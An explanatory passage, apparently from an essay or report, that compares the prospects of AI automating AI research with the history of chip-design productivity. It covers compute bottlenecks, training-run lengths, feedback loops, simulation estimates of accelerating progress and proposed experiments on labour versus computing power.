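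In his model, AI also has to use less computing power per task, because a fixed number of chips has to cover a growing number of tasks. By his central estimate, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed for progress to keep accelerating. The same doubling raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold. He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%.

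Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't a probability. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which may be the most important constraint. The model treats a task's length as its difficulty, and chip design gives reason to doubt that assumption. For example, deciding which processor gets the memory when both timers run out takes a minute, but an AI agent can't do it reliably without information about what the customer needs.

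### Comparing AI research with chip design

Each new bottleneck in chip design needed its own kind of software, which could take years to arrive. Logic synthesis, for example, took about ten years to spread across the industry.

Most of that delay shouldn't carry over to AI research, because a company doesn't have to invent a new program when the slow step changes from writing code to analysing results. A single agent, for example, took the VerCore processor through every stage from RTL to layout.

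But the agent relied on specialised tools that people had spent years building, and it could move quickly between stages because each stage already had a way to check the work. AI research has no quick way to check whether a small model's result will hold for a large one, so an AI doing the research has to wait for the large experiment, just as a person does.

AI research, like chip design, also faces physical limits. Better software can't make a training run instant, just as no design tool could stop transistors from leaking. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more. If each generation of models helps to design the next and needs its own three-month run, a company can't complete more than four generations a year. It could shorten the wait by training more efficiently, or by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, but nobody knows the limits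 of those methods.

As chip engineers became more productive, they designed larger chips, so the amount of work also grew. AI research seems to follow the same pattern, since companies train larger models as they get more computing power, and new ideas become harder to find. Growing work limits how much effort a company saves, but it doesn't necessarily limit progress. The roadmap's model chip for 2011 had 16 times as many gates as the one for 2001, but took about a quarter more work to design.

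Chip design even had a feedback loop, as Chan and colleagues point out, because better chips ran better design tools. By the roadmap's rough figures, designers' productivity grew by about 33% a year from 1990 to 2001 and 29% a year from 2001 to 2011. Productivity kept growing despite the bottlenecks, but the growth rate didn't rise, even with the feedback loop. People still did much of the work that the tools couldn't do, and new chips took years to design and manufacture.

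Chan and colleagues think AI research could differ from chip design because AI might do a growing share of the work, and companies can start using better software almost immediately. They calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else limited it, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. They use estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* of how much AI software has improved for each increase in research effort. These estimates are uncertain enough that progress could also slow down. Chip design never met the conditions Chan and colleagues describe, so its history can't rule out an acceleration under them.

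Reuse accounted for most of the measured gain in chip designers' productivity, and it is the hardest part of chip design to compare with AI research. AI companies can copy a trained model, much as chip designers copied finished blocks, and run the copies as millions of researchers. But these identical researchers may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same result.

It is less clear whether researchers can reuse the results of experiments. A chip designer can reuse RTL from an old product by running synthesis again for a new manufacturing process. If AI researchers could likewise rely on small experiments to predict what works in large models, they would need far fewer large experiments. Whitfill and Wu give the example of experiments a thousandth of the full size, which would let a company run a thousand times as many. In their model, that would raise the ceiling a thousandfold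 without removing it. To remove it, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

AI companies could test how much a shortage of computing power slows their research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, possibly using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If teams with twice the labour did almost as well as teams with twice the labour and twice the computing power, computing power would not yet be much of a bottleneck. It could still become one at a thousand times the labour, so companies would have to repeat the test as they added more AI researchers.
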